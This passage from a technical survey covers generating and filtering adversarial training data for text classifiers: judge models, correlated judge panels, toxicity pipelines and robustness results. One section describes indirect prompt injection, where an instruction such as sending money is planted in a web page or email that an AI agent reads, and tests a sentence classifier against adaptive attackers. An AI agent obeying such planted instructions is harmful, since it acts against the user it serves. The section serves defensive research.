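A direct way to test validity is to have a judge model label the new text without seeing the seed, but the judge's own accuracy limits how well this works. *LBA* (2026), which describes a word-swapping attack, reports that GPT-4o gave the correct label to 91.5% of unaltered film reviews and 89.4% of unaltered news stories. A filter that requires GPT-4o to agree with the intended label would reject about one in ten of these examples, even before any perturbation made them harder to label. Some of those disagreements probably come from labeling errors in the datasets.

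Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data*, warn that using language models to score and filter data introduces biases specific to the judging model. That model also needs a definition of what to accept, which is harder to write than it looks.

Zinkovich, Antonov and colleagues (2025) tested this in *SPARTA* on questions about images. Their target models mark the part of a picture that answers a question, such as what a girl might be using to eat her dessert. An adversarial paraphrase asks the same thing but makes the model mark the wrong part. The researchers labeled 310 pairs of original and paraphrased questions by hand and compared their labels with those of two judge models.

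The best prompt tested contained detailed instructions, ten examples and a scale from 1 to 5, and only paraphrases that scored 5 passed. With Qwen3-32B as the judge, 53% of the paraphrases that passed were valid, compared with 48% for another prompt with the same scale. The reported rates fit a total of 111 valid pairs. If that total is right, Qwen passed 198 pairs with the best prompt, 105 of them valid, so it caught nearly every valid paraphrase but also accepted 93 invalid ones.

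Together, two simple filters raised precision to 67% and lowered recall from 95% to 85%, removing about 47 bad pairs and 11 good ones. One filter rejected any change in capitalisation or final punctuation, and the other required an embedding similarity of at least 0.825. With the same filters and a simple yes-or-no prompt, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B reached 80% precision but missed 40% of the valid paraphrases.

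Part of the low precision arises because Zinkovich and colleagues define validity so strictly that a missing full stop makes a paraphrase invalid. That error would rarely matter for training, but others would. For example, one attack turned "the sauce" into a riddle about a component that is "neither the main ingredient nor the garnish". The judges tended to accept such riddles, although a reader couldn't tell whether the answer was the sauce, the oil or the dressing.

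#### Which model should judge

Using the generator to judge its own examples is convenient, but the generator may repeat its misunderstanding of the label. In *Truth or Twist?*, Wang and colleagues tested how the relationship between generator and judge affects the result. They used five generators, 15 judges and three tasks (news topics, film-review sentiment and SNLI). Each judge was the generator itself, a model from the same family, a distilled model (one trained on another model's outputs), or an independent model. Some of the independent judges had been fine-tuned on the task's ordinary training data.

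For each type of relationship, Wang and colleagues counted how often its judges came closest to the flip rate that the study's 90 readers had found, and how often they came furthest from it. They then divided the first count by the second:

| Judge | Closest ÷ furthest |
|---|---|
| Independent, not fine-tuned on the task | 2.17 |
| Distilled | 0.83 |
| Independent, fine-tuned on the task | 0.54 |

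The fine-tuned judges, BERT and RoBERTa, were generally the best at labelling ordinary texts, scoring about 95% on news, but they did poorly on edited news. People thought that 87% of one set of edits by Llama 3 8B had changed the topic, while by BERT's labels only 18% had. A classifier that has learned a dataset's usual cues may keep relying on them after an edit has changed the correct label.

The study compares overall rates, not verdicts on individual texts. A filter depends on those individual verdicts, and a judge could match people's flip rate exactly while disagreeing with them about which texts had flipped. People were an imperfect standard too, since their agreement with each other was moderate (a Cohen's kappa of 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). One edited baseball report has the pitcher Randy Johnson striking out "14 deals" in a game at the "National Exchange". It is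 unclear whether this is now a business story, and a reader who doesn't know Johnson is more likely to think so.

Wang and colleagues also trained a small BERT classifier on 500 original texts and their counterfactuals, using labels from each judge in turn, and tested it on counterfactuals labelled by people. On SNLI, accuracy was 28.9% without counterfactuals. Averaged over the five generators, it was 37.0% with labels from Phi-4, 28.7% with labels from Mistral-Large and 26.8% with labels from RoBERTa. Phi-4 and Mistral-Large are independent models that weren't fine-tuned on SNLI, so independence alone didn't make a judge useful. On news, accuracy was 30.7% without counterfactuals and lower with labels from every judge.

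### How much a panel of judges adds

A second and a third judge can catch mislabelled examples that the first one missed, if they make different mistakes. The table uses the invented run again, in which the target model's failures contain 2,700 mislabelled and 3,240 valid examples. Each judge passes 15% of the mislabelled examples and 90% of the valid ones, and an example is kept only if all three judges pass it.

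| Judges | Mislabelled left | Valid left | Share mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,700 | 3,240 | 45% |
| Three that err together | 405 | 2,916 | 12% |
| Three with partly shared errors | 164 | 2,579 | 6% |
| Three that err independently | 9 | 2,362 | 0.4% |

If the judges err independently, the chance that all three pass a mislabelled example is $0.15^3$, or about 0.3%. If they always make the same mistakes, the chance is 15%, the same as with one judge. The third row assumes that all three share a single verdict on 39% of the examples and decide independently on the rest. Real panels seem closest to that row.

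The 39% comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Kohli had nine models from seven companies label 1,000 MNLI pairs, each of which 100 people had already labelled, and took the people's majority as the correct answer. The correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics turns this into an effective number of independent votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar{\phi}}=\frac{9}{1+8\times 0.391}\approx 2.18$$

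Here $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar{\phi}$ is the average correlation. For three judges, the same correlation gives about 1.7 votes. *VAULT* uses three judges from different companies and says its unanimity rule "guarantees maximal label fidelity", but this would be true only if the judges' errors never coincided.

Kohli's panel reached 72.0% accuracy by majority vote, compared with about 94% for a simulated panel of independent judges with the same individual error rates. All nine judges were wrong on the same 51 pairs, compared with less than one pair for independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

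A bias towards one label is especially dangerous in a filter when the judges share it. Contradictions made up 16.5% of the correct labels, but 51% of the errors on the pairs that every judge got wrong were false predictions of contradiction. If a generator is asked to write a contradiction but produces a neutral hypothesis, a panel with this bias may well approve it.

Kohli tried several remedies:

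- Adding judges beyond the fifth brought only 0.22 more effective votes.
- Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.
- Using one judge per company lowered the effective number to 1.93, because the best models failed on the same hard pairs.
- Weighting the votes, even with access to the correct answers, closed at most 11% of the gap to an independent panel, apart from one unstable method.

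The best single judge did as well as the panel on MNLI and better on SNLI (84.2% to 77.7%). But a researcher needs correct labels to find out which judge is best.

*SynthAVE* (2026) reports a more favourable result from using 21 combinations of models and prompts to check synthetic labels for online shopping. The panel was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, but it did better than every individual judge. Error correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. In Kohli's data the difference was much smaller, and the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.60. Choosing models from different companies therefore doesn't guarantee independent errors. Measuring the correlation on a few hundred hand-labelled examples is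 safer, and Kohli's estimate was stable from about 200.

Most of Kohli's items were ambiguous, since at least 80% of people agreed on only 179 of the 1,000. The judges would probably do better on clear examples. But the texts that the target model gets wrong are also likely to include many ambiguous ones, so Kohli's items are a fairer test of an adversarial filter than an ordinary benchmark.

### A complete filtering pipeline

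Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues (2024), in *TaeBench*, filtered adversarial examples for toxicity detectors, which flag abusive comments. They ran 25 versions of word- and character-based attacks to make toxic comments look harmless. Many of the results really were harmless. One attack turned "incompetent idiots" into "capable geeks". People then rated 200 texts from each stage of the filtering:

| Stage | Texts left | Still toxic (%) | Natural (%) |
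|---|---|---|---|
| Raw output | 936,742 | 88.53 | 79.63 |
| Exact duplicates removed | 475,248 | 88.78 | 81.63 |
| Grammar checker | 425,048 | 88.71 | 80.90 |
| Naturalness classifier | 401,782 | 87.97 | 85.25 |
| Toxicity filter | 264,672 | 94.17 | 85.99 |

Half of the raw output was duplicates, so the pipeline rejected 72% of all texts but 44% of the distinct ones. The grammar and naturalness checks did not measurably improve label accuracy, since a sentence can be fluent but no longer toxic.

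The toxicity filter accepted a text only if two models classified it as toxic. One was Mistral-7B with five demonstrations, which was right 76% of the time. The other was a RoBERTa classifier that Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned on about 3,000 attacked texts with human labels. Fine-tuning raised the share of toxic texts the classifier recognised in a test set of attacked comments from 56% to 93%. In *Truth or Twist?*, however, fine-tuning was associated with worse judging, but those judges were trained on ordinary examples. Judges seem to need training on the kind of text they will filter.

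#### The effect on training

Zhu and colleagues added the same number of either filtered or unfiltered examples to the training data of two toxicity detectors. They also tested a mixture that included harmless comments altered until a detector flagged them. The table shows the percentage of toxic attacks each detector missed and the percentage of altered harmless comments it wrongly flagged.

| Added examples | DistilBERT: missed | DistilBERT: false alarms | Detoxify: missed | Detoxify: false alarms |
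|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.99 | 56.38 | 54.28 | 1.59 |
| Unfiltered | 16.55 | 76.31 | 22.92 | 23.81 |
| Filtered | 14.58 | 75.05 | 23.25 | 23.02 |
| Filtered, with harmless comments balanced | 16.29 | 53.02 | 22.92 | 3.97 |

Adversarial training helped far more than filtering. Filtering lowered DistilBERT's rate of missed attacks by two percentage points and left Detoxify's about the same. One reason is that the unfiltered data was already fairly clean. About 11% of its texts were no longer toxic, compared with about 6% after filtering. Including harmless comments among the added examples made a bigger difference than filtering. When every added example was toxic, the detectors learned to flag too much, even with correct labels.

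The test attacks came from the same 25 versions as the training attacks, and Zhu and colleagues had filtered them too. The results therefore don't show how the detectors would handle a new kind of attack.

### What strict filters throw away

The most valuable adversarial examples are valid texts that are hard to classify, but judges tend to get hard texts wrong. The toxicity filter, for example, removed 137,110 texts. Based on human ratings before and after filtering, about 33,000 of those were no longer toxic and about 104,000 still were, so about three-quarters of the rejected texts had the right label. The ratings came from samples of 200, so the margin of error is wide, but most of the rejected texts were probably valid.

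Requiring unanimity is even stricter. In Kohli's experiment, all nine judges gave the correct label to only 290 of the 1,000 pairs. If a generator had written those pairs and labeled them all correctly, a filter requiring all nine judges to agree with its labels would have discarded 71% of them.

The losses also change the mix of the remaining examples. The invented run assumed that a judge passes 90% of valid examples, regardless of difficulty. Suppose instead that it passes 98% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones, and that a sixth of the 3,240 valid failures are hard, which keeps the average at 90%. Under a unanimity rule, three independent judges would keep 2,541 of the 2,700 easy examples but only about 68 of the 540 hard ones, so the hard share would fall from 17% to under 3%. Three judges that always err together would keep 270 of the hard ones. Independent judges are better at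 removing wrong labels, but under this rule they also discard more hard examples.

To lose fewer valid examples, a researcher can have people review the examples on which the judges disagree instead of deleting them. In the run with independent judges, about 27% of the valid failures would get fewer than three votes, and almost all of those would get at least one. People could also review a sample of the unanimous rejections to see whether the judges share a blind spot.

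Human annotation is expensive, so people labelled only a few thousand sampled texts for *TaeBench*, and models filtered the rest. Three annotators judged each sampled text, and a fourth settled any disagreement. People disagree on ambiguous examples, as models do, but their mistakes overlap less. Kohli estimated that ten people provide the equivalent of 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models.

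Checking a random sample of the final training set takes less work and gives an estimate of its label noise. The sample has to be drawn after the target model and the judges have filtered the candidates, because the error rate among the raw candidates can greatly underestimate the noise in the final set. If 94% of 200 sampled texts are valid, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 90% to 97%. Narrowing that range to one percentage point on either side would take more than 2,000 texts.

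## Does training on generated examples make models more robust?

Adversarial training usually helps against the attack that supplied the training examples. Researchers often hope the model will also resist kinds of perturbation missing from its training data and people who are trying to fool it. Robustness to one of these is weak evidence of robustness to the others, and any of the gains may come with lower accuracy on clean inputs.

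### The same kind of attack

The toxicity detectors in the previous section are typical. They improved a lot, but only on attacks from the programs that generated their training examples.

In *Single Word Change is All You Need*, Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024) studied attacks that replace only one word. They had noticed that two-thirds of CLARE's successful attacks on movie reviews changed a single word, and that the same words often worked. For example, putting "online" into business stories repeatedly made a news classifier label them as technology.

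They measure this weakness in two steps. For each word $w$ in the vocabulary $V$, $\kappa(w)$ is the share of correctly classified texts whose predicted label changes when $w$ replaces some word in the text. The classifier's robustness is then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{w \in V}\kappa(w).$$

If a vocabulary had only three words, and they could flip 30%, 10% and 5% of the texts, the average would be 15% and $\rho$ would be 85%. For a BERT classifier, 95% of the words could each flip at least 6.5% of news stories and 12.4% of movie reviews. Calculating $\rho$ exactly for the news stories took 197 hours on a graphics processor, so Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues usually estimate it by trying the most promising swaps first. The estimate misses some flips, so it is slightly too high.

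The paper's training examples come from simple word swaps, although its subtitle mentions large language models. In half of each training batch, a program makes the swap that the classifier's gradient indicates is most damaging. The other half mixes original texts, random swaps, and swaps that insert words typical of other labels. Every text keeps its original label. The table shows BERT's results in per cent before and after this training. The attack in the last column changes one word and must keep the text similar to the original.

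| Dataset | Clean accuracy | $\rho$ on test data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 93.7 → 94.3 | 90.1 → 94.1 | 82.7 → 33.7 |
| Movie reviews | 87.7 → 87.5 | 77.2 → 83.1 | 93.5 → 61.8 |
| SST-2 | 80.6 → 79.3 | 76.6 → 80.5 | 82.1 → 68.8 |
| Hate speech | 94.5 → 93.7 | 71.4 → 92.5 | 92.1 → 64.4 |

Clean accuracy hardly changed, and the attack success rate fell by 30 points on average. Training on random swaps alone lowered it by only 8 points, so targeting the classifier's weak points helped. The gains were smaller for DistilBERT, and the attack success rate against it didn't fall at all on movie reviews. The attack fooled even the best retrained classifier on a third of the texts it had classified correctly.

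A high $\rho$ isn't always good, because the measure counts every flip as a failure, including correct ones. If "love" becomes "hate" in a short review, the classifier should change its answer. On the movie-review training data, the estimated $\rho$ reached 99.8%, which means only about 60 words in a vocabulary of 30,000 could flip a typical review from any position. A short review probably has more than 60 words that should flip it. Part of the gain may therefore be the obstinacy that Chen and colleagues found after standard adversarial training, and testing the classifier on counterfactual examples would show whether it is.

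### Kinds of attack missing from the training data

The single-word training also gave some protection against TextFooler, BAE and CLARE, which may change several words. Their success rates fell in 20 of 24 tests. But these attacks also swap words, and many of their successes change only one, so the retrained classifiers faced attacks similar to their training examples. The protection may not extend to less similar changes, since in the counterfactual experiments described earlier, training RoBERTa on insertions made it worse at handling negation.

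#### Clinical trials

A 2024 competition tested larger differences between training and test data, because the organisers wrote the test perturbations and didn't publish the details until testing was over. *SemEval-2024 Task 2* (Jullien, Valentino and Freitas, 2024) describes the task, a form of NLI with two labels. The model has to decide whether a premise from a breast-cancer trial report entails or contradicts a statement. The training set had 1,700 statements, none of them perturbed. The test set had 500 original statements and 5,000 perturbed versions.

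The perturbations reworded a statement, contradicted it, changed its numbers or units, or added a medical definition irrelevant to the answer. A change to the numbers or units might turn a treatment's length from 14 days into 2 weeks, which keeps the label, or into 3 hours, which changes it. GPT-3.5 wrote all of these except the definitions, and people corrected its output.

Jullien and colleagues scored the systems by F1 on the original statements and by two further measures on the perturbed ones:

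- *Consistency* is how often a model gives the same answer to the original and the perturbed statement when the correct label hasn't changed.
- *Faithfulness* is how often a model changes its answer when the correct label has changed, counting only statements whose original version it got right.

Several teams trained on perturbations they had created themselves, often with GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Systems with extra training data beat the others by 0.056 on F1, 0.132 on faithfulness and 0.062 on consistency, where 1 is a perfect score. The comparison isn't controlled, because the systems ranged from BERT to Mixtral, and the extra data included human-written NLI datasets such as ANLI as well as generated text. The highest faithfulness score, 0.95, came from a team that prompted GPT-4 without fine-tuning.

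Jullien and colleagues doubted that models trained on a team's own perturbations would be robust to entirely new ones. Their test was only partly new, since some teams had used the same generator to make the same kinds of edit.

Two of the teams compared the same model with and without perturbed data, which is better evidence. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DKE-Research at SemEval-2024 Task 2*, asked GPT-3.5 to rephrase each entailed statement and to contradict it with a minor change. They then added statements in which a program had swapped a medical term for a similar one, and finally multiple-choice questions about numbers, also written by GPT-3.5. The table shows DeBERTa-large's test results in per cent, with each row adding to the training data of the row above.

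| Training data | F1, original statements | Faithfulness | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | 77.25 | 67.13 | 71.06 |
| + rephrased and contradicted statements | 75.52 | 78.24 | 74.01 |
| + swapped medical terms | 75.05 | 78.59 | 74.42 |
| + questions about numbers | 74.09 | 79.98 | 74.54 |

Faithfulness rose by almost 13 points and F1 fell by 3. Wang and colleagues suggest that noisy data caused some of the drop in F1. For instance, GPT-3.5 might write a question about a patient's age that the trial report doesn't answer. They leave removing such examples to future work.

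The faithfulness gain may also be partly an illusion, because the model became much more likely to answer "contradiction" after the extra training. The 500 original test statements include 250 entailed ones, and every figure in the paper's precision column corresponds to a whole number of statements out of 250, which makes sense only if the precision and recall columns are swapped. With the columns switched back, the model called 273 of the 500 statements entailed before the extra training and 217 after it.

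Predicting contradiction too often raises the faithfulness score, because most label changes in the test go from entailment to contradiction. Consistency doesn't reveal this bias, since a model that always gives the same answer is perfectly consistent. The model probably did learn something about contradictions, but the harm from overpredicting them shows up only in F1.

Verma and Raithel (2024), in *DFKI-NLP at SemEval-2024 Task 2*, got almost no benefit from perturbed data. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and made their perturbations with simpler tools than a prompted model. Expanding abbreviations using a medical database gave 533 new statements, and changing numbers gave 355 more. After training on both sets, F1 went from 0.75 to 0.76 and consistency from 0.68 to 0.70, but faithfulness fell from 0.78 to 0.75. Faithfulness rose to 0.82, with F1 and consistency unchanged, when they added no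 text and used a second model trained to give extra weight to the training examples that were hard for Mistral.

#### Attackers who adapt

Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, tested a generator from 2026 against attackers who revise their texts. The attackers use indirect prompt injection, which means planting an instruction, such as one to send money to a certain account, in a web page or email that an AI agent reads on a user's behalf. The agent may obey the instruction. The defence is a small classifier that labels each sentence as malicious or harmless and deletes the malicious ones before the agent reads the text.

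The classifier takes two inputs, both computed with a fixed encoder. The first is the embedding of the sentence by itself, and the second is the change in the embedding of the user's request and the whole text when the sentence is removed. The second input helps the classifier judge the sentence in light of the request, since an instruction to pay a bill might be normal in answer to one request and suspicious in answer to another.

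For the extra training data, DeepSeek-V4-Flash rewrote each planted instruction three times in each of seven styles, keeping the attacker's goal. A program dropped duplicates and unreadable answers. The generator never received the classifier's answers, so by the definitions in the first section this is closer to data augmentation than to adversarial training, although Liu and colleagues use the second name. They fine-tuned the classifier on the loss

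$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{original}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{paraphrased}},$$

where $\alpha$ sets the weight of the paraphrases.

The test attacks were much stronger than the training paraphrases. Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote each planted instruction over six rounds, with feedback after each round on whether the attack had worked. The table shows the share of user tasks the agent (GPT-4o-mini) completed without an attack, and the share of these adaptive attacks that succeeded.

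| Defence | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDojo: successful attacks | AgentDyn: tasks completed | AgentDyn: successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8 | 52.5 | 46.7 | 35.1 |
| Classifier, no paraphrases | 57.6 | 8.0 | 36.7 | 8.6 |
| Paraphrases, $\alpha = 0.005$ | 57.1 | 6.6 | 26.7 | 8.3 |
| Paraphrases, $\alpha = 0.01$ | 50.5 | 3.8 | 26.1 | 6.5 |
| Paraphrases, $\alpha = 0.05$ | 41.7 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 1.6 |

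Most of the protection came from the classifier. The paraphrases helped further on AgentDojo, where a weight of 1% halved the remaining successful attacks but lowered task completion by 7 points.

AgentDojo resembles the classifier's training data, though, because Liu and colleagues based that data on examples from it. AgentDyn has longer tasks, new tools and new attack goals. On AgentDyn, a weight of 0.5% lowered attack success by only 0.3 points but lowered task completion by 10 points, and a weight of 5% left an agent that could do almost nothing. The classifier presumably deleted ordinary sentences that resembled instructions. The exact drop in task completion is uncertain because the figures without paraphrases seem to come from a single training run, while the others average three.

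The paraphrases still worked better than the simplest alternative, making the classifier stricter. When Liu and colleagues lowered its threshold for calling a sentence malicious from 0.5 to 0.25, 6.9% of attacks on AgentDyn succeeded and the agent completed 18% of its tasks. With paraphrases at a weight of 1%, fewer attacks succeeded and the agent completed more tasks.

The loss of usefulness also depended on the kind of task. In banking and Slack tasks, attack success fell a lot and the agent stayed as useful or nearly so, while in GitHub tasks it lost much more usefulness than it gained in security. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend choosing $\alpha$ separately for each use.

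### Human adversaries

People make larger edits than most attack programs do, and they learn from each other's successes. In *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it*, Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues (2023) asked whether a program could learn to imitate human attacks and so prepare a model for later ones. They treated the 16,946 training examples from the first of ANLI's three rounds as past attacks and the other two rounds as future attacks.

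The target model was BERT-Large, trained on SNLI and MNLI and then on the first round. The generator was a T5 model, fine-tuned instead of prompted. It was chosen to be about as good at NLI as BERT-Large, so that any gain would come from imitating people and not from a stronger model's knowledge. Most methods in earlier sections use a generator far more capable than the target.

They tried two ways of imitating the attacks:

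- In *direct imitation*, T5 learns to write the human attacker's hypothesis when given the premise and the label. It then writes up to 100 new hypotheses for each premise.
- In *imitation with controlled exploration*, T5 learns to write the hypothesis from the premise, and a small classifier reads T5's internal states as it writes. Before each new word, the program adjusts T5 slightly so that the text fits the intended label better.

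The second method mostly recombines phrases from existing attacks. For example, it combined a hypothesis about the growing population of Nassau County with a text about Crystal Mountain Resort to produce "Crystal Mountain population increased from 2010 to 2016."

The table shows accuracy in per cent. The last two columns show clean accuracy, which Sinha and colleagues reported for only some of the models.

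| Training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI and MNLI only | 21 | – | – | 90 | 86 |
| + human attacks from round 1 | 44.1 | 32.5 | 29.4 | 82 | 77 |
| + TextFooler's versions of them | 24.1 | 27.9 | 30.3 | 13 | 7 |
| + BERT-Attack's versions of them | 35.1 | 29.0 | 31.3 | – | – |
| + direct imitation | 48.2 | 39.1 | 40.2 | 74 | 69 |
| + controlled exploration | 50.1 | 43.4 | 39.9 | 75 | 66 |

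Both kinds of imitation raised accuracy on future attacks by about 7 to 11 percentage points. The gains are real, since each test set has at least 1,000 items and extra training on the original human attacks didn't help as much. The best figures in the paper's abstract, 43.4% on round two and 40.2% on round three, come from different generators, so no single model reached both. All the retrained models still got at least half of the human attacks wrong.

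The generator had to learn from attacks. When T5 instead learned to imitate ordinary SNLI and MNLI examples, direct imitation gave 28.1% on round two and 29.4% on round three. Controlled exploration gave 33.7% and 33.5%, slightly more than training on the human attacks alone.

Clean accuracy on MNLI fell from 86% to 77% after training on the human attacks, and then to 66% after controlled exploration. The last stage of training seems to have used only the generated examples, so mixing in ordinary data might have prevented some of the loss.

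This also makes the comparison with TextFooler less fair than it looks. A score of 7% on MNLI is far worse than guessing, so the model must have learned something false. TextFooler keeps the texts on which the target model disagrees with the intended label, and about half of those labels were wrong. A model trained only on such texts may learn to avoid its own first answer, even when it is right. Small edits did harm in this setting, but they might have been harmless or even useful if mixed with clean data.

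#### How many examples it took

Sinha and colleagues varied the number of human attacks that direct imitation could learn from. With 500, accuracy on round two was 30.8%, below the 32.5% baseline of a model trained on the human attacks without generated examples. With 1,024, it was 36.5%. Accuracy on round one passed the baseline only with about 8,000. A researcher would therefore need at least a thousand good human attacks before this method improved accuracy.

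Accuracy on round two also rose with the number of generated examples, from 31.6% with 1,000 to 39.1% with 850,000, then fell slightly with 1.6 million. Even the smallest set raised accuracy on round three, to 36.2%.

When the generator learned from the first two rounds, controlled exploration raised accuracy on the third round from 38.4% to 42.8%. This 4.4-point gain was smaller than the 10.5-point gain when the generator learned from only one round, probably because the model had already learned more from the larger set of human attacks.

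#### Hate speech

The second test used a hate-speech dataset whose later rounds also contain human attacks. Sinha and colleagues measured AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random hateful text higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. They generated examples from round two and tested on rounds two to four.

| Training data | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
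| Human examples only | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| + TextFooler | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| + BERT-Attack | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| + direct imitation | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| + controlled exploration | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.79 |

The generated examples clearly helped against the round they imitated. The evidence that they help against future rounds is much weaker than on ANLI, because direct imitation didn't help and controlled exploration's gain of 0.02 is about the size of its standard error. The word-swapping attacks helped slightly on round two, perhaps because people had made half of that data by small substitutions.

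Neither test involved people attacking the retrained models. The later ANLI attacks targeted other models, and people attacking the new classifier would look for its remaining weak points. The gains are therefore evidence of robustness to the kinds of text that people write, but they don't show that the models would withstand people who adapt their attacks. Kazoom and colleagues got a similar result with a prompted generator, a gain of about six points on ANLI, but the odd starting accuracy makes it hard to interpret.

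### What makes a generated example useful

Researchers often judge an attack by how often it fools the model, how many of its labels are correct, or how closely its texts resemble real attacks. Sinha and colleagues found that none of these predicted which generated data would help. They labelled 100 examples from each of three generators by hand, and measured the attack success rate on only the correctly labelled ones:

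| Generator | Correct labels | Attack success against the target | Accuracy on round 2 after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 51% | 98% | 27.9% |
| Direct imitation | 39% | 87% | 39.1% |
| Controlled exploration | 78% | 88% | 43.4% |

TextFooler's examples fooled the model most often. They also had more correct labels than direct imitation's and were more similar to the human attacks of round two, according to MAUVE, which compares two collections of texts. But training on them made the model worse, while direct imitation produced useful data even though most of its labels were wrong.

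This doesn't mean that filters are pointless. Sinha and colleagues reported no statistically significant correlation between these measures and accuracy after training, but the correlation for labels rests on three generators, and with three points a correlation has to exceed 0.99 to be significant. Their figures for "label noise" also match the share of *correct* labels, so the positive correlations, between 0.19 and 0.47, mean that cleaner labels went with slightly better results.

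The correlation between attack success and round-one accuracy was −0.98. The paper gives a p-value of 0.20, but a correlation that strong across four data points gives 0.02, which would count as significant. On these figures, the attacks that fooled the target most often were the least useful, although TextFooler accounts for most of the effect.

Comparing the two imitation methods gives a better idea of what filtering can do. Controlled exploration, which was designed to reduce wrong labels, doubled the share of correct ones. Accuracy rose by 1.9 points on round one and 4.3 on round two, and fell by 0.3 on round three. The methods differ in other ways, but a modest gain from cleaner labels fits what Kazoom and colleagues found with their judges, and the small effect of filtering toxic comments. It doesn't fit the early experiment with 32 seeds, probably because each wrong label matters more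 in such a small set.

A filter that requires examples to stay close to the seed is risky because it favours small edits, which did worst here. A high attack success rate is also no reason to prefer a generator. It is safer to train a model on a small sample of each generator's output, with and without the filter, and compare the results on human attacks that the generator hasn't seen. This takes more computing than counting correct labels, but it measures robustness.

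### Alternatives to writing more text

Some researchers try to get more robustness from each generated text. In *Prompt Perturbation Consistency Learning for Robust Language Models*, Qiang, Nandi and colleagues (2024) worked on voice assistants, which must identify what a user wants (the intent) and the details of the request (the slots). They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on such requests and perturbed the test data with synonyms, paraphrases and similar-sounding words. For example, "give me more lite" became "give mi moore lite", and the model tried to look up a person called Mi Moore, although the user wanted brighter lights.

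Their method, consistency training, shows the model an original request and a perturbed copy together, and penalises it for treating them differently. The loss has three parts:

$$L = \lambda_1 L_{\text{clean}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{perturbed}} + \lambda_3\, \mathrm{JS}(\hat y_{\text{clean}}, \hat y_{\text{perturbed}})$$

The first two terms are the ordinary losses on the original and the copy. The third is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the model gives the same output probabilities for both texts and grows as the probabilities move apart. The weights $\lambda$ have to be tuned for each dataset.

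The table shows how much of the performance lost to perturbations each method recovered, averaged over the three kinds of perturbation.

| Method | Added examples | Intents | Slots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency penalty, no loss on the copies | 3,000–6,000 | 9% | 15% |
| Ordinary loss on one copy of each request | 3,000–6,000 | 46% | 49% |
| Ordinary loss on several copies | about 50,000 | 58% | 59% |
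| Both losses on one copy | 3,000–6,000 | 59% | 69% |

The consistency penalty did little without labelled copies, but with them it matched or beat training on about ten times as much data. The exception was slot filling with paraphrases, where the larger set recovered 74% of the loss and consistency training recovered 60%. A paraphrase can differ in length from the original, so Qiang and colleagues compared only the average probabilities over the whole answer, a cruder test of agreement.

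The model was tested on the same kinds of perturbation it had trained on, so the results are evidence only of robustness to those kinds. The reported measure is also the relative drop in accuracy from clean to perturbed data, which can shrink because clean accuracy has fallen. A consistency penalty still needs valid examples, because if a rewrite has changed the correct label, the penalty pushes the model to give both texts the same answer anyway.

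#### Perturbing the embeddings

Liu and colleagues also trained their classifier without any paraphrases, by disturbing the embeddings of malicious sentences. For an embedding $x$, the program looks for a small change $\delta$ that makes the classifier $g$ as wrong as possible:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(g(x+\delta),\, 1\big)$$

Here 1 is the label "malicious", and the limit $\epsilon$ applies to each number in the embedding. Liu and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to a quarter of the average size of those numbers. They approximate the search with a single step in the direction that raises the loss fastest, and recompute that step for each batch so the disturbances always target the current classifier. The paraphrases stay the same throughout training.

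The results were nearly the same as with paraphrases. The table shows the percentages of tasks completed and adaptive attacks that succeeded for the two methods at equal weights.

| Weight and method | AgentDojo: tasks | AgentDojo: attacks | AgentDyn: tasks | AgentDyn: attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01, paraphrases | 50.5 | 3.8 | 26.1 | 6.5 |
| 0.01, embeddings | 49.4 | 4.2 | 24.7 | 6.9 |
| 0.05, paraphrases | 41.7 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 1.6 |
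| 0.05, embeddings | 44.0 | 2.1 | 7.0 | 2.9 |

At a weight of 1%, paraphrases did slightly better than perturbed embeddings on all four measures. At 5%, they led to fewer successful attacks but also fewer completed tasks. The similarity between the two methods is surprising, since a perturbed embedding needn't match any real sentence. It also means that a researcher can get most of the benefit without a generator, which avoids its omissions, invented content and departures from the prompt. Wrong labels are still possible, because a perturbation may move a malicious sentence into a region where harmless ones lie.

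This is one experiment with one small classifier on top of a fixed encoder. The comparison might give a different result if a researcher trained the whole language model.

Yousefi Jordehi, Mirroshandel and Rambow (2026), in *Label-Aware Pseudo-Training Sample Generation for Text Classification*, also avoid writing text, because a language model's rewrites can change the meaning or add invented content. They insert a few artificial tokens, which don't have to match real words, into a training text and use a language model to adjust the tokens' embeddings until the original label is as probable as possible. Adding these modified texts to the training data improved accuracy on several text-classification benchmarks.

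Yousefi Jordehi and colleagues also describe a 2025 comparison by Cegin and colleagues, in which older augmentation methods, given enough seed examples, often matched or beat paraphrasing by a language model at much lower cost.

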